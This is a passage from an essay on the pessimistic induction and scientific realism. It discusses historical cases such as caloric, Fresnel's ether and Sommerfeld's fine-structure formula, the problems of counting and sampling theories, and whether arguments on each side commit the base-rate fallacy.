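where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, which raises Newton's figure by about 18% and removes the discrepancy.

Laplace thought compression warmed air because it released caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. But his formula for the speed of sound depends only on how much air warms when it is compressed quickly, and physicists still use it even though they no longer believe in caloric.

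Vickers gives Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound as the best-known novel prediction of the caloric theory. It is novel only in the looser sense, because people had measured the speed of sound long before Laplace. The case is also weak evidence for missing hypotheses, because Rumford and others had already proposed that heat is motion. Something close to the modern theory was therefore among the known hypotheses while most experts preferred caloric.

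### Fresnel's ether and the bright spot

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of diffraction, the bending of light around obstacles, in a competition at the Paris Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its center, which he considered absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan comments that if this does not count as empirical success, "nothing does."

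The spot appears because the center of the shadow is equally far from every point on the disc's edge, so light waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Predicting this requires assuming that light is a wave and that overlapping waves add together. The prediction doesn't depend on what is waving, which Fresnel thought was the ether.

Maxwell's electromagnetic theory kept the wave behavior of light, including Fresnel's principle that a wave's energy depends on the square of its amplitude. Fresnel had stated this principle in terms of how far the molecules of the ether move, but physicists kept using it after they discarded the ether in the twentieth century.

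It can still be hard to say exactly which assumptions a prediction needs. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, points out that Poisson and Fresnel derived the bright spot differently, and argues that the details pose a problem for realists who would believe only a theory's indispensable parts.

This theory was accepted and successful by any reasonable standard. Whether it was false depends on whether the ether was central to it. If the ether was central, the correct account was also missing from the hypotheses under consideration, because nobody in 1818 had proposed that light was an electromagnetic wave that needs no medium.

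### Sommerfeld's formula

The twentieth-century case that worries realists most comes from the early quantum theory of the atom. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model, an electron circles the nucleus in one of a limited set of orbits and gives off light when it jumps to an orbit of lower energy. The jumps produce hydrogen's spectral lines, its characteristic colors of light. Under high magnification, some of these lines separate into finer lines, called the fine structure.

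In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld allowed the orbits to be ellipses and took account of relativity, which makes the electron's mass increase with its speed. Orbits that would otherwise have had the same energy then differed slightly. His formula for the energies is

E = mc² × [1 + (Zα)² ÷ (n + √(k² − (Zα)²))²]^(−1/2)

Here m is the electron's mass at rest, c is the speed of light, Z is the number of protons in the nucleus and α is a constant of about 1/137. The whole numbers n and k fix the size and shape of the orbit.

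The formula also applied to other atoms stripped of all but one electron, and Friedrich Paschen's measurements of helium convinced most physicists. But Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, notes that the formula gives only the energies, so predicting the lines also required rules about which jumps occur. Physicists tried six versions of these rules between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted perfectly. They still kept their confidence in the theory, and as late as February 1925 Werner Heisenberg wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape".

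In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum theory that gives exactly Sommerfeld's formula, although its electrons have spin and do not follow orbits. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) confirms that physicists still accept the formula for atoms with one electron. However, the symbols have changed meaning. Sommerfeld's k described the shape of an orbit, while in Dirac's theory it is the electron's total angular momentum, including spin, plus one half.

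Sommerfeld's derivation depended on the elliptical orbits, so it is difficult to dismiss them as an idle part of his theory. Many physicists think he was lucky because he left out both the spin and the wave behavior of electrons, and the two errors canceled out. Including the wave behavior but not the spin makes the calculated splitting of hydrogen's second energy level 8/3 times too large. Vickers objects that spin is not a separate, removable part of Dirac's theory, and he argues that Dirac's and Sommerfeld's theories share enough mathematical structure to explain why they agree. Even if Vickers is right, Sommerfeld was badly wrong about what electrons do inside an atom.

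This case is the strongest evidence of the four for a high catch-all probability. Physicists accepted the theory and it was extremely accurate, but its central picture was false, and nobody had yet stated the theory that would replace it.

Michele Pizzochero's *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) has since added a case of success by luck. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny classical particles. His theory explained why the ratio of a metal's thermal conductivity to its electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same for all metals. But it overestimates how much heat the electrons can store and underestimates the average square of their speed, each by a factor of roughly a hundred. The two errors nearly cancel in the ratio, so correcting only one of them ruins the agreement with experiment.

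Drude's theory is a good counterexample to the claim that accurate results must come from a true description, but it is less clear that it should count as a successful theory later judged false. Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz had found the regularity in 1853, so Drude's success was novel at most in the looser sense. Electrons, the main entity in his theory, also exist, although he was wrong about how they behave.

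### Did the parts that mattered survive?

Realists have a general reply to cases like these. In 1993 the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which scientists use in its explanations, from posits that the theory merely presupposes. Psillos independently developed a similar view, that a theory's success supports only the claims essential to that success. If later scientists kept those claims, the theory's replacement is no reason to distrust the corresponding parts of today's theories.

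The reply works well for Laplace and fairly well for geology before the 1960s, which Laudan cited because most geologists denied that continents move. Kitcher answers that their successes came in areas where continental movement made no difference.

Applying the reply requires a way to identify the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. Vickers proposes looking for the weakest claim that would still yield the prediction. For example, "the passengers are 50 kg too heavy" implies "the passengers are too heavy". If the weaker claim is enough to predict that the plane won't take off, the success of the prediction gives no support to the figure of 50 kg. Similarly, "compression heats air by squeezing out caloric" implies "compression heats air", which is all that Laplace needed.

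Even experts can misjudge which assumptions a prediction needed. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff calculated the pattern that light makes after passing through an opening in a screen. His results were extremely accurate, but modern calculations show that his assumptions about the light inside the opening were badly wrong. In 2011 Saatsi and Vickers argued that these false assumptions were needed for the prediction. Two years later Vickers withdrew the argument because the pattern might depend on only some of what Kirchhoff assumed. He left open whether that part was approximately true.

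The weakest claim can also be too weak to be interesting. One could always replace a theory with the statement that things behave as if it were true, which makes all the same predictions. Less extremely, one could keep only the theory's mathematical structure, as Poincaré did. By that standard, even Sommerfeld's theory might have survived. But a record of surviving equations would not show how often scientists were right about what exists.

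Stanford raised a deeper objection in 2006. We use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so the two sets would match even if today's theories were wrong.

Psillos replies that we can answer the two questions separately. His example is Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Einstein accepted that Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds of this rotation per century, and he credited Newton's law of attraction for that success. He then showed that his own theory reproduced the law as an approximation and explained the remaining rotation. So we can identify the source of an old theory's success without relying on the new theory.

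This answers the charge that the method must be circular, but it does not show that scientists can usually tell which parts of their theories will last. The ether gives reason to doubt this, since Maxwell, according to Laudan, thought it was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Vickers suggests that scientists could work backwards from a successful prediction and ask at each step what was necessary, but he admits that this might only identify some of the parts that are not needed. Until someone can identify in advance, with reasonable accuracy, the parts responsible for a theory's success, the survival of such parts in past cases gives limited guidance about which parts of a current theory to believe.

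### False according to whom?

"False" in these lists means false according to present science, a standard that can change. Rossetter uses this standard explicitly, calling part of a theory approximately true if current theories have approximately retained it.

Laudan himself gives examples of rejected ideas that were later revived. For most of the nineteenth century, chemists seemed to have refuted William Prout's proposal that heavier atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. Physicists now know that every nucleus contains protons, and a proton is the nucleus of ordinary hydrogen. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was out of favor for about thirty years before it became orthodox, in modified form, in the 1960s. A historian could have listed Prout's idea as a mistake in 1880, or Wegener's in 1940.

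Some current theories also conflict with one another. Lyons points out that general relativity and quantum field theory cannot both be strictly true, and that combining them gets the acceleration of the universe's expansion wrong by about 120 orders of magnitude. At least one of the theories that historians use as a standard will therefore need correction.

Some verdicts are much safer than others. No likely change in physics would bring back the crystalline spheres, since spacecraft have flown through where they were supposed to be. The verdict on Sommerfeld's elliptical electron orbits depends more on current theory. Most physicists say that an electron in an atom has no definite path, but in the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics it does have one, though not Sommerfeld's ellipse.

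## Counting theories and sampling the record

To estimate a failure rate from the historical record, a historian has to decide what counts as one theory, which theories belong to the population and how to sample them. Historians who agree about every event in the history of science can still get very different rates if they make these decisions differently.

### What counts as one theory

Newtonian mechanics includes laws of motion, a law of gravity and claims about absolute space and time. A historian might count its replacement as a single failure, or might count each law and claim separately and find that some did better than others. Engineers still use the laws of motion, which are very accurate at ordinary speeds, but physicists no longer believe in absolute space.

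A historian could also count one failure for each question a replaced theory addressed. Ruhmkorff calls a single scientific issue, such as how temperature and pressure interact, a "domain", and a collection of related domains a "field". He points out that Newtonian mechanics is a candidate theory for both the motion of projectiles on Earth and the orbits of the planets. Its replacement then counts as at least two failures, and more if the tides and the pendulum are separate domains.

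Suppose a historian has a list of ten theories, and scientists have replaced three of them, including Newtonian mechanics. The failure rate depends on which theories the historian splits up:

| Method of counting | Replaced | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory counts once | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Newtonian mechanics counts as 11 theories | 13 | 20 | 65% |
| One of the surviving theories counts as 11 | 3 | 20 | 15% |

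Philosophers have not settled on a unit for counting theories. Fahrbach uses "theory" broadly enough to cover laws of nature, individual theoretical statements and sets of statements. According to Saatsi, people in the debate have mostly just assumed that someone could say what makes something one theory rather than two.

The choice of what to count affects the argument in the philosopher Seungbae Park's *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction* (2011), which counts terms. Park argues that most central terms of successful past theories refer to real things, even if every such term from before 1900 failed to. The twentieth century produced far more science, and its terms include "neutron", "black hole", "DNA" and everything in the periodic table. He compares adding the earlier failures to pouring a cup of salty water into a freshwater lake. But the periodic table has 118 elements, so it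 gives Park at least 118 successes, while the phlogiston theory gives him only a few failures. Counting the periodic table and the phlogiston theory as one chemical theory each would give one success and one failure.

Questions are a better unit than theories or terms for estimating how often the truth is missing from the list. On Ruhmkorff's definition, each domain has a set of mutually incompatible theories, exactly one of which is true. For any domain and date, a historian can therefore ask whether anyone had stated the true theory, and the answer is yes or no however many laws and posits the theory contains. The historian still has to decide how finely to divide the questions, and questions about projectiles and planets will usually have the same answer.

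### Refutations per theory and per field

Fahrbach gives two ratios for N fields and R refuted theories. The first, R ÷ (R + N), is the refuted share of all successful theories so far. The second, R ÷ N, is the average number of refutations per field, so it isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. If every field has had three theory changes, the refuted share is 3/4 and the average is 3. If b is the refuted share, the average per field is b ÷ (1 − b), so the two ratios are close only when refutations are rare. A refuted share of 5% corresponds to 0.053 refutations per field.

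Scientific fields sometimes merge or split, though Fahrbach assumes for simplicity that they never do. Maxwell, for example, explained electricity, magnetism and light with one theory. Suppose that three fields have each refuted one theory, and that a single new theory then replaces the accepted theory in all three. Scientists have now refuted six theories. If the historian still counts three fields, the new theory is counted three times and the refuted share is 6/9, or 67%. If the historian counts one merged field, the new theory is counted once and the share is 6/7, or 86%.

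### The turnover fallacy

Adding up the changes in all fields conceals how they are distributed. In 2002 the philosopher Marc Lange named the resulting mistake the turnover fallacy, which Saatsi explains with a company board. You have just replaced one of the board's ten members, and you learn that its membership has changed 240 times in the past ten years. The other nine members may have served for the whole ten years while your seat changed hands 240 times, so the total doesn't show that most of the ten will probably be gone within a year.

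(In that case you should still worry. You replaced someone, so yours is the seat that keeps changing hands. Similarly, a theory that recently replaced another is in a field where theories do get replaced.)

The same thing can happen with Fahrbach's fields. If 300 changes are spread evenly over 100 fields, the refuted share is 3/4. The share is also 3/4 if all 300 changes took place in ten of the fields, with 30 in each, although the other 90 fields have never changed their theory. In the second case, scientists today still accept at least 90 of the 100 theories that were accepted at any given moment.

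Lange says that an argument for the probable falsity of most current theories needs the premise that, at most times in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false by today's standards. This is harder to establish than the usual premise that most of the theories ever accepted were false. It fails in the history with ten unstable fields, where no more than 10% of the accepted theories were false at any time.

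Lange's premise suits someone who looks at the theories in a current textbook and wonders how many are wrong. A total count gives each short-lived theory as much weight as one that lasted for centuries, whereas a count at a given moment includes one theory per field. But the result of the second count depends on the moment chosen. Suppose that all 100 fields changed theories in 1750, 1825 and 1900. Every theory accepted in 1890 would be false by today's standards, but none accepted in 1950 would be, because those are the theories we now use to judge the others. For the count to be informative, the moment has to be far enough in the past for scientists to have had time to discover the mistakes.

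Saatsi replies that the fallacy does not affect the pessimistic induction as he reconstructs it. The conclusion of his statistical version is that a current successful theory is probably false, not that scientists will replace it. The no-miracles argument is based only on a theory's success, not on how long scientists have accepted it. If success is no guide to truth, Saatsi argues, then theories in stable fields are no more likely to be true than all the others, most of which were false. Realists could answer that truth best explains why a theory is both successful and long-lived, but Saatsi knew of no one who had developed that argument.

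This reply is a good defense of the attack on the no-miracles argument, but it does not justify using 3/4 as the probability that a particular theory is false. That figure is the chance that a theory drawn at random from all 400 has been refuted. Scientists have refuted 30 of the 31 accepted theories (97%) in each of the ten unstable fields, and none in the other 90. Nobody who knew which kind of field a theory came from would use the combined figure of 3/4. Saatsi is right, however, that stability doesn't establish truth, since a theory can also last because it hasn't been properly tested.

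The rate of theory change varies a lot in practice. Park (2018), in *The Grand Pessimistic Induction*, takes two examples from Wray. Physicists changed their theory of light four times in less than 120 years, between the early nineteenth century and the early twentieth, while Ptolemy's astronomy went unchallenged for about 1,200 years. Wray therefore warns against generalizing from "an unnatural grouping" of theories developed in very different circumstances.

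The problem with narrower groups is that they contain fewer cases. Wray sees this as a dilemma for arguments like Putnam's, which have a large body of evidence only because they group very different theories together. Fahrbach notes that a "field" could be anything from a subject with one theory at a time to the whole of natural science. At the narrow end, a historian of light would have to estimate a failure rate from about five theories.

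Those five theories are not independent cases, either. Ruhmkorff gives the example of Hercule Poirot, Agatha Christie's detective, who finds that five of six suspects have convincing alibis. Poirot becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Competing theories about the same question also exclude one another, so refuting some of them can make the rest more probable, which a simple projection of the failure rate ignores. But Poirot's inference depends on the murderer probably being one of the suspects, and whether the true scientific theory is probably among those already proposed is the point in dispute.

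### Mizrahi's random samples

Moti Mizrahi argues in *Historical Inductions* that lists such as Laudan's and Vickers's cannot support a general failure rate because their compilers chose the cases instead of sampling at random, which would give every theory in the population the same chance of selection. He compares citing a few chosen theories against realism to citing a few healthy smokers against the claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer.

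Mizrahi had already tried random sampling in 2013. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher's blog post, quotes his method. He searched four reference works (dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science) for the word "theory". He relied on the word because he found it unclear how to separate one theory from another. For instance, the modern evolutionary synthesis could be one theory, or its claims about natural selection and genetic drift could be separate theories. The search found 124 instances, and he drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of them, or 27% if theories still under debate also count as false.

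Wray called this work "preliminary" and thought it premature to settle the issue with 40 theories and a similar sample of 40 supposed laws. Mizrahi responded with more sampling in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries, and again drew a sample of 40.

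| Status | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | 80% | electrons, enzymes, isotopes, covalent bonds |
| Abandoned | 3 | 7.5% | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | 12.5% | superstrings, the multiverse, jumping genes |

A sample of 40 is small but still useful. By a standard calculation, 3 abandoned entries out of 40 are compatible with a rate of roughly 3% to 20% among all 1,046. Even if the five debated entries all turn out to be mistakes, the range is only about 10% to 35%. This result would therefore be very unlikely if most of the 1,046 entries were about abandoned posits.

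Some of the classifications are questionable. Epigenesis is the idea that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of existing in miniature from the start. Biologists accept this idea, although they abandoned the vital forces that some early supporters believed in. Kyle Stanford lists epigenesis as a theory that replaced another. Biologists have also long accepted the existence of "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that can move within the genome. On the other hand, Mizrahi writes in a note that caloric and phlogiston were in the sample, but neither is among the 40 entries he lists. With so few abandoned entries, one or two corrections would change the rate considerably, though not enough to make failures a majority.

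The unit of counting is a bigger difficulty. Most of the entries are names of things or processes, such as "ion", "molecule" and "oxidation", and they are far from independent. Polar bonds, covalent bonds, valence bonds and molecular orbitals all belong to the modern theory of chemical bonding. The sample also includes both "resonance" and "mesomerism", an older name for resonance in molecules. If chemists overturned their theory of bonding, several entries would change status together. The sample therefore contains far fewer than 40 separate tests of scientists' judgement. The blog post adds that the dispute over realism is usually supposed to be about fundamental theories, and that some of the theories in the earlier sample are probably not fundamental.

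The paper also notes that even these low rates are awkward for the no-miracles argument. If 15% to 27% of theories turn out to be false, a successful but false theory is hardly a miracle. The rates are still compatible with the weaker realist claim that successful theories are probably true.

### Abandoned theories that never reached the dictionary

Mizrahi's random draw gave every dictionary entry the same chance of selection, but it could not select a posit that the editors had left out. People mainly use dictionaries of physics and chemistry to look up current science, so the editors have less reason to include posits that scientists gave up long ago. This is survivor bias, and drawing more entries from the same books would not reduce it.

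Mizrahi notes that the historical companion covers science since the Renaissance and that the dictionaries include discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston. But those two are among the most famous failures in science, and editors may well have omitted obscure ones. The blog post suggests checking whether the failure rate is higher in the historical companion alone.

A short calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let s be the share of abandoned posits among the dictionary entries, and let q be an abandoned posit's chance of having an entry, divided by a surviving posit's chance. The share of abandoned posits among all posits that scientists ever accepted is then

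s ÷ (s + q × (1 − s))

Taking s as 7.5%, from Mizrahi's second sample, gives the following results.

| Chance of an entry, relative to a surviving posit (q) | Share of all posits abandoned |
|---|---|
| Equal | 7.5% |
| One half | 14% |
| One fifth | 29% |
| One tenth | 45% |
| One twentieth | 62% |

Most posits would have failed if an abandoned one were less than about one twelfth as likely as a retained one to have an entry. Mizrahi does not estimate q, and it is hard to guess. One half seems too high for dictionaries of current science, but one twentieth would mean that editors almost never include abandoned posits. Someone could measure q by taking posits from a nineteenth-century scientific dictionary, separating those that scientists later abandoned from those they kept, and looking both groups up in the current dictionaries.

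The problem is worse in Mizrahi's other samples, which come from a search of journal articles for "posit" and related words. He found 32 current posits in 50 results from the life sciences, where the matching articles date from 1982 to 2016, and 42 in 50 results from physics. He points out that both numbers are larger than the 12 theories on Laudan's list and the 20 on Vickers's. But Laudan and Vickers chose how many examples to include, and Mizrahi could have found more current posits by reading more search results. Biologists writing after 1982 also had little reason to posit vital forces, so the search could hardly have found the failures.

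Mizrahi also counts words in an archive of journals. Since 1995, for example, more than half of the physics publications each year have contained the word "field". But the word also appears in ordinary phrases such as "field of research", and scientists can keep a word while changing the theory behind it. Ptolemaic astronomers used "planet" for the wandering stars, while Copernicus used it for bodies that orbit the Sun. Mizrahi answers that a word can keep referring to the same thing when people change their description of it. This answer is reasonable for counting posits but not for counting theories, since Ptolemy's theory of the planets was wrong even if he and Copernicus were talking about the same planets.

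He also argues that if the history of science were a "graveyard", no posit would have dominated a field or lasted for more than two centuries, as oxygen and molecules have. That would follow only if all posits failed. If 80% failed, there would still be many long-lived ones.

### Which theories are "past"?

Park argues that the pessimistic induction relies on biased statistics, because all twelve theories on Laudan's list were prevalent before 1900. He says a fair sample would include theories from both before and after that date, mostly from the twentieth century, when scientists produced far more knowledge. This is a sound objection to treating Laudan's list as a sample, but Park's remedy favors realism, since a theory from 1980 has had much less time to fail than one from 1780. The blog post makes a similar point about Mizrahi's sample. Scientists design a theory to fit the data they have,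 and contrary evidence takes time to accumulate.

A pessimist might try to avoid the objection by defining "past" theories as those scientists accepted before 1900. Park replies that the date is arbitrary, and that any good reason for choosing it would probably also be a reason to think science has changed since then. Defining past theories as those scientists once accepted but no longer do would be worse, because the failure rate would be 100% by definition. Park points out that scientists accepted special relativity in the past and still do, so it belongs in the count too.

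By 2015 Wray had conceded that scientists may not have rejected most theories of the recent past. According to Park's 2018 paper, Wray also held that we can use only the most recently developed theories to judge what to expect of today's. Those theories are probably the most similar to current ones, but scientists have had the least time to discover their failures.

### Following old textbooks forward

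A better sample would start from what scientists believed at a past date, before anyone knew which beliefs would last. A historian could collect the standard textbooks of 1900, draw explanatory claims from them at random and find out what happened to each one. A physics textbook from that year might contribute both the ether and the conservation of energy. Every claim in the book would have the same chance of being selected, however few people remember it now. Because all the claims come from one date, the sample would also give the kind of snapshot that Lange's premise requires. Repeating this with textbooks from 1850 and 1950 would show whether the failure rate had changed, provided the historian checked each set of claims after the same period, such as 50 years.

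One group of historians should first read only the old textbooks, write down the question each claim was meant to answer, and decide which parts of the answer were central. A second group should then judge whether scientists still accept those parts. Otherwise the historians could decide that whatever survived must have been central, as Stanford complains that realists do. Claims that scientists still accept stay in the sample as cases that have not failed so far, and statistical methods known as survival analysis can account for them.

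To learn about missing hypotheses, the historians would also need to know whether anyone had published the central idea of each abandoned claim's present-day successor by the date of the textbook. Suppose they follow 400 claims from 1900 and find that scientists later abandoned 100 of them, and that in 60 of those cases nobody had proposed the successor by then. The failure rate is 25%, but the present answer was missing for only 60 of the 400 claims, or 15%.

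The sample would have to be fairly large, partly because claims from the same theory tend to stand or fall together. If each theory contributes m claims and the correlation between their fates is r, then n claims are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten claims per theory and a correlation of 0.5, 400 claims are worth only about 73. For a failure rate near 20%, this raises the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 9. Taking one claim from each of 400 theories would avoid the loss, but there may not be that many theories in the textbooks of a single date.

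Textbook authors also prefer material they consider settled, so the failure rate from textbooks would probably be too low for new or disputed hypotheses. For those, historians could sample from the review articles and conference proceedings of the time, which would include proposals that never reached a textbook.

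## Whether the argument neglects base rates

Some philosophers object that the pessimistic induction ignores a base rate, the share of all candidate theories that were true. They think that even if a fair sample of past theories showed that most of the successful ones were false, this would be poor evidence about today's theories, or even about whether success is a sign of truth. The same objection applies to the no-miracles argument, so it is a problem for realists as well as their critics.

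### A test for a rare disease

Magnus and Callender explain the mistake with a medical test in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004). One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test always detects it, but 5% of healthy people test positive too. If 1,000 people take the test, the one person with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease, or about 2%.

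Devitt (2019), in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, recounts that most of the staff and students who answered a question like this at Harvard Medical School said 95%. But the 5% error rate is the share of healthy people who test positive, and the question was what share of people who test positive have the disease. That depends on how common the disease is. If half the population had it, there would be 500 true positives and 25 false ones, and 95% would be the right answer. The base-rate fallacy is drawing a conclusion from a test's error rates without considering how common the condition is.

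### The charge against realists

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument commits this fallacy. Realists reason that a true theory would probably succeed and a false one probably would not, so a successful theory is probably true. ("True" here means "approximately true.") Dyck (2023) gives a counterexample in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*. If 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed, but only one theory in 1,000 is true, a successful theory has less than a 2% chance of being true.

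Magnus and Callender give a valid version of the argument. Pr(S) is the probability that a theory is successful, and Pr(S | T) is the probability that it is successful given that it is true.

1. Pr(S) is high.
2. Pr(S | T) is high.
3. Pr(S | not T) is low.
4. So Pr(T | S) is high.

With 0.9, 0.95 and 0.05 for the three premises, the conclusion comes out at 0.997. But if true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5%, a 90% overall success rate requires about 94% of theories to be true, so anyone who accepts all three premises has already accepted a very high base rate of true theories.

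Psillos replied in 2009 that ignoring base rates is sometimes reasonable. One of his reasons was that truth explains a theory's success and falsity does not, so it doesn't matter if true theories are rare. Dyck answers that doctors who reasoned this way would diagnose the disease in everyone who tested positive, because having the disease explains a positive result and being healthy does not. About 98% of those diagnoses would be wrong. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, also rejected an attempt to rescue that argument and saw no realistic hope of another.

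Some of the dispute is about whether "fallacy" is the right word. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* defends realists by arguing that people neglect a base rate only if they have access to it, and nobody has access to this one. Classical statisticians often work without a prior for a similar reason. In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier quotes Egon Pearson, a founder of classical statistics, who recalled that it was "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values" to prior information. This may excuse realists from carelessness, but it doesn't help someone who needs a prior for the catch-all hypothesis.

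### Lewis's charge against the pessimistic induction

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, made the same kind of objection to Putnam and Laudan, arguing that Laudan's successful but false theories may show only that true theories used to be scarce, not that success is an unreliable sign of truth. Similarly, if nearly everyone who takes a medical test is healthy, most of the positive results can be false even if the test is good.

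Wray (2011), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, sets out Lewis's example. Of 125 theories, five are true. One in five true theories is unsuccessful and one in five false theories is successful, so four true theories and 24 false ones succeed. Lewis chose the numbers to match Laudan's estimate of six discarded theories for each survivor.

The table shows how much the base rate matters. Each row has 1,000 theories, and 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones succeed.

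| True theories | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 40 | 36 | 96 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 600 | 540 | 40 | 93% |

Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 past theories were true, but 600 of 1,000 present theories are. Among successful past theories, historians would find more than five false ones for each true one. They would be badly wrong to expect the same ratio today, because successful present theories would include more than 13 true ones for each false one. Dyck compares this to testing for a rare disease that mainly affects children of Scandinavian descent. A positive test is weak evidence of the disease in a randomly chosen person but may be strong evidence in a Scandinavian child.

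If Lewis is right that true theories have become more common, and the error rates have stayed the same, then successful theories must have become more common too, which historians could check. In the table they rise from 116 in 1,000 to 580. Saatsi quotes Lewis as accepting that successful theories were rare in the past and are common today. Saatsi finds this incredible if "successful" is meant in realists' usual strict sense, and suggests a glance through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics*. His objection is fair against a figure like 60%, but a realist could manage with a lower one. If 30% of today's theories were true, only 34% would be successful, and about four-fifths of those would be true.

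### A dilemma for both sides

Magnus and Callender think that neither side can win an argument of this general kind. Suppose historians establish that six out of seven successful past theories were false:

Pr(not T | S, past theory) = 6/7

To apply this figure to present theories, a pessimist also needs the share of true theories to have stayed about the same:

Pr(T | present theory) ≈ Pr(T | past theory)

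Realists will deny that past and present theories include the same proportion of true ones, and pessimists cannot prove it without knowing how many present theories are true. Better sampling would not settle the matter. Magnus and Callender compare the problem to pouring half the balls from one urn into another, then drawing only from the second. Even random draws are a good guide to the first urn only if both urns have the same mixture.

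According to Magnus and Callender, the no-miracles argument presents realists with a dilemma. If realists know roughly how many current theories are true, they must have independent grounds for believing those theories and no longer need the argument. If they do not know, they have to assume that a significant share are true, which is what their opponents dispute.

The argument may still be needed even if the base rate is known. Epidemiologists know how common many diseases are and still need tests to find out who has them. Someone who knew that 30% of current theories were true would not yet have good reason to believe any particular one, but in the table a theory's success would raise its probability from 30% to 79%. Realists who don't know the base rate have a more serious problem, because it is hard to see how they could find it. Doctors can wait for symptoms or order a more expensive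 test, but Magnus and Callender point out that a true theory never develops further symptoms.

They recommend giving up general arguments about science and looking at particular questions, for which scientists can often find the base rates they need. When physicists were looking for the W particle, for instance, other events could have produced similar observations, but physicists had well-tested theories of those events and could work out how often they would occur. This approach works for known sources of error, but it doesn't supply the probability that the catch-all requires, which covers explanations nobody has thought of.

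### A good test that mostly passes false theories

Wray defends the pessimistic induction while granting that success might be a reliable test in Lewis's sense. In Lewis's example, one in seven successful theories is true, compared with one in 97 unsuccessful ones, so success counts in a theory's favor. But realists want to believe today's successful theories, which is reasonable only if most successful theories are true.

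Wray shows that somewhat better numbers would not be enough. If one theory in ten is true and the test is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, nine true theories and nine false ones out of 100 succeed. Scientists could safely use such a test to discard theories, but not to decide which to believe.

He also doubts that success has fixed error rates like those of a medical test. Renaissance astronomers in Europe were often satisfied with predictions that put a planet within 15° of its actual position. By Copernicus's time they expected predictions to be within about 5°, and by the 1630s closer still. More false theories can meet a loose standard than a strict one, so the rate of false positives was probably higher in the Renaissance.

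This point could help realists, because it would make present successes better evidence of truth than past ones. Wray warns that accuracy does not show a theory is true, since physicists refined Newton's theory for two centuries and now regard it as false. His warning is sound, but a historian would still have to allow for the change in standards before applying an old failure rate to new theories.

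### Which theories to count

Saatsi thinks Lewis's error rates are not even well defined. The false positive rate is the share of false theories that are successful, and it is unclear which unsuccessful theories to include in the total. The total could include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the scientific journals.

In the first row of the table, 98 of 980 false theories succeed, a rate of 10%. If historians leave out obscure failures and count only 196 false theories, the same 98 successes make a rate of 50%. If they include every poorly developed proposal and count 9,800, the rate is 1%. Whether success was a reliable test would then depend on how many false theories historians counted.

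However, there would still be 98 successful theories that were false and 18 that were true. The share of successful theories that were false does not depend on how many unsuccessful ones historians include. Saatsi's objection therefore weakens Lewis's claim that success may have been a reliable test all along, but not his warning that the old ratio may no longer hold.

Realists have also objected to the choice of population. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the charge of fallacy wrongly assumes random sampling. Devitt quotes her example of a doctor who orders a test because a patient has symptoms. The base rate for the whole population is then the wrong one to use, because people with symptoms are more likely to have the disease.

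Devitt limits the population to well-established theories, those that scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on. All of these theories are successful, whether true or false, because scientists would not have accepted them otherwise. Success therefore cannot be used to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the only relevant base rate is the share of well-established theories that are true. Devitt says realists are not neglecting this base rate, since their thesis is that it is high.

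Magnus and Callender had anticipated a restriction like this and called it sample selection bias. Devitt's position seems stronger here, because realists may choose which theories to make claims about. But he agrees that the no-miracles argument has not supported their claim enough. Pessimists can also adopt his restriction and calculate what share of well-established past theories were false. They would get a ratio like Laudan's, and would again need a reason to think it still holds.

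Devitt notes that realists usually present the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation, not as a calculation. Dyck points out that this makes it harder for them to use Lewis's reply that some false theories succeeded because there were so many false theories. A realist who says that only truth can explain success has to reject this explanation.

### Estimating the base rate from successes

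In 2018 the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed estimating the base rate from how many theories make successful predictions, because people cannot observe how many theories are true. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström, 2025) explains and defends the method.

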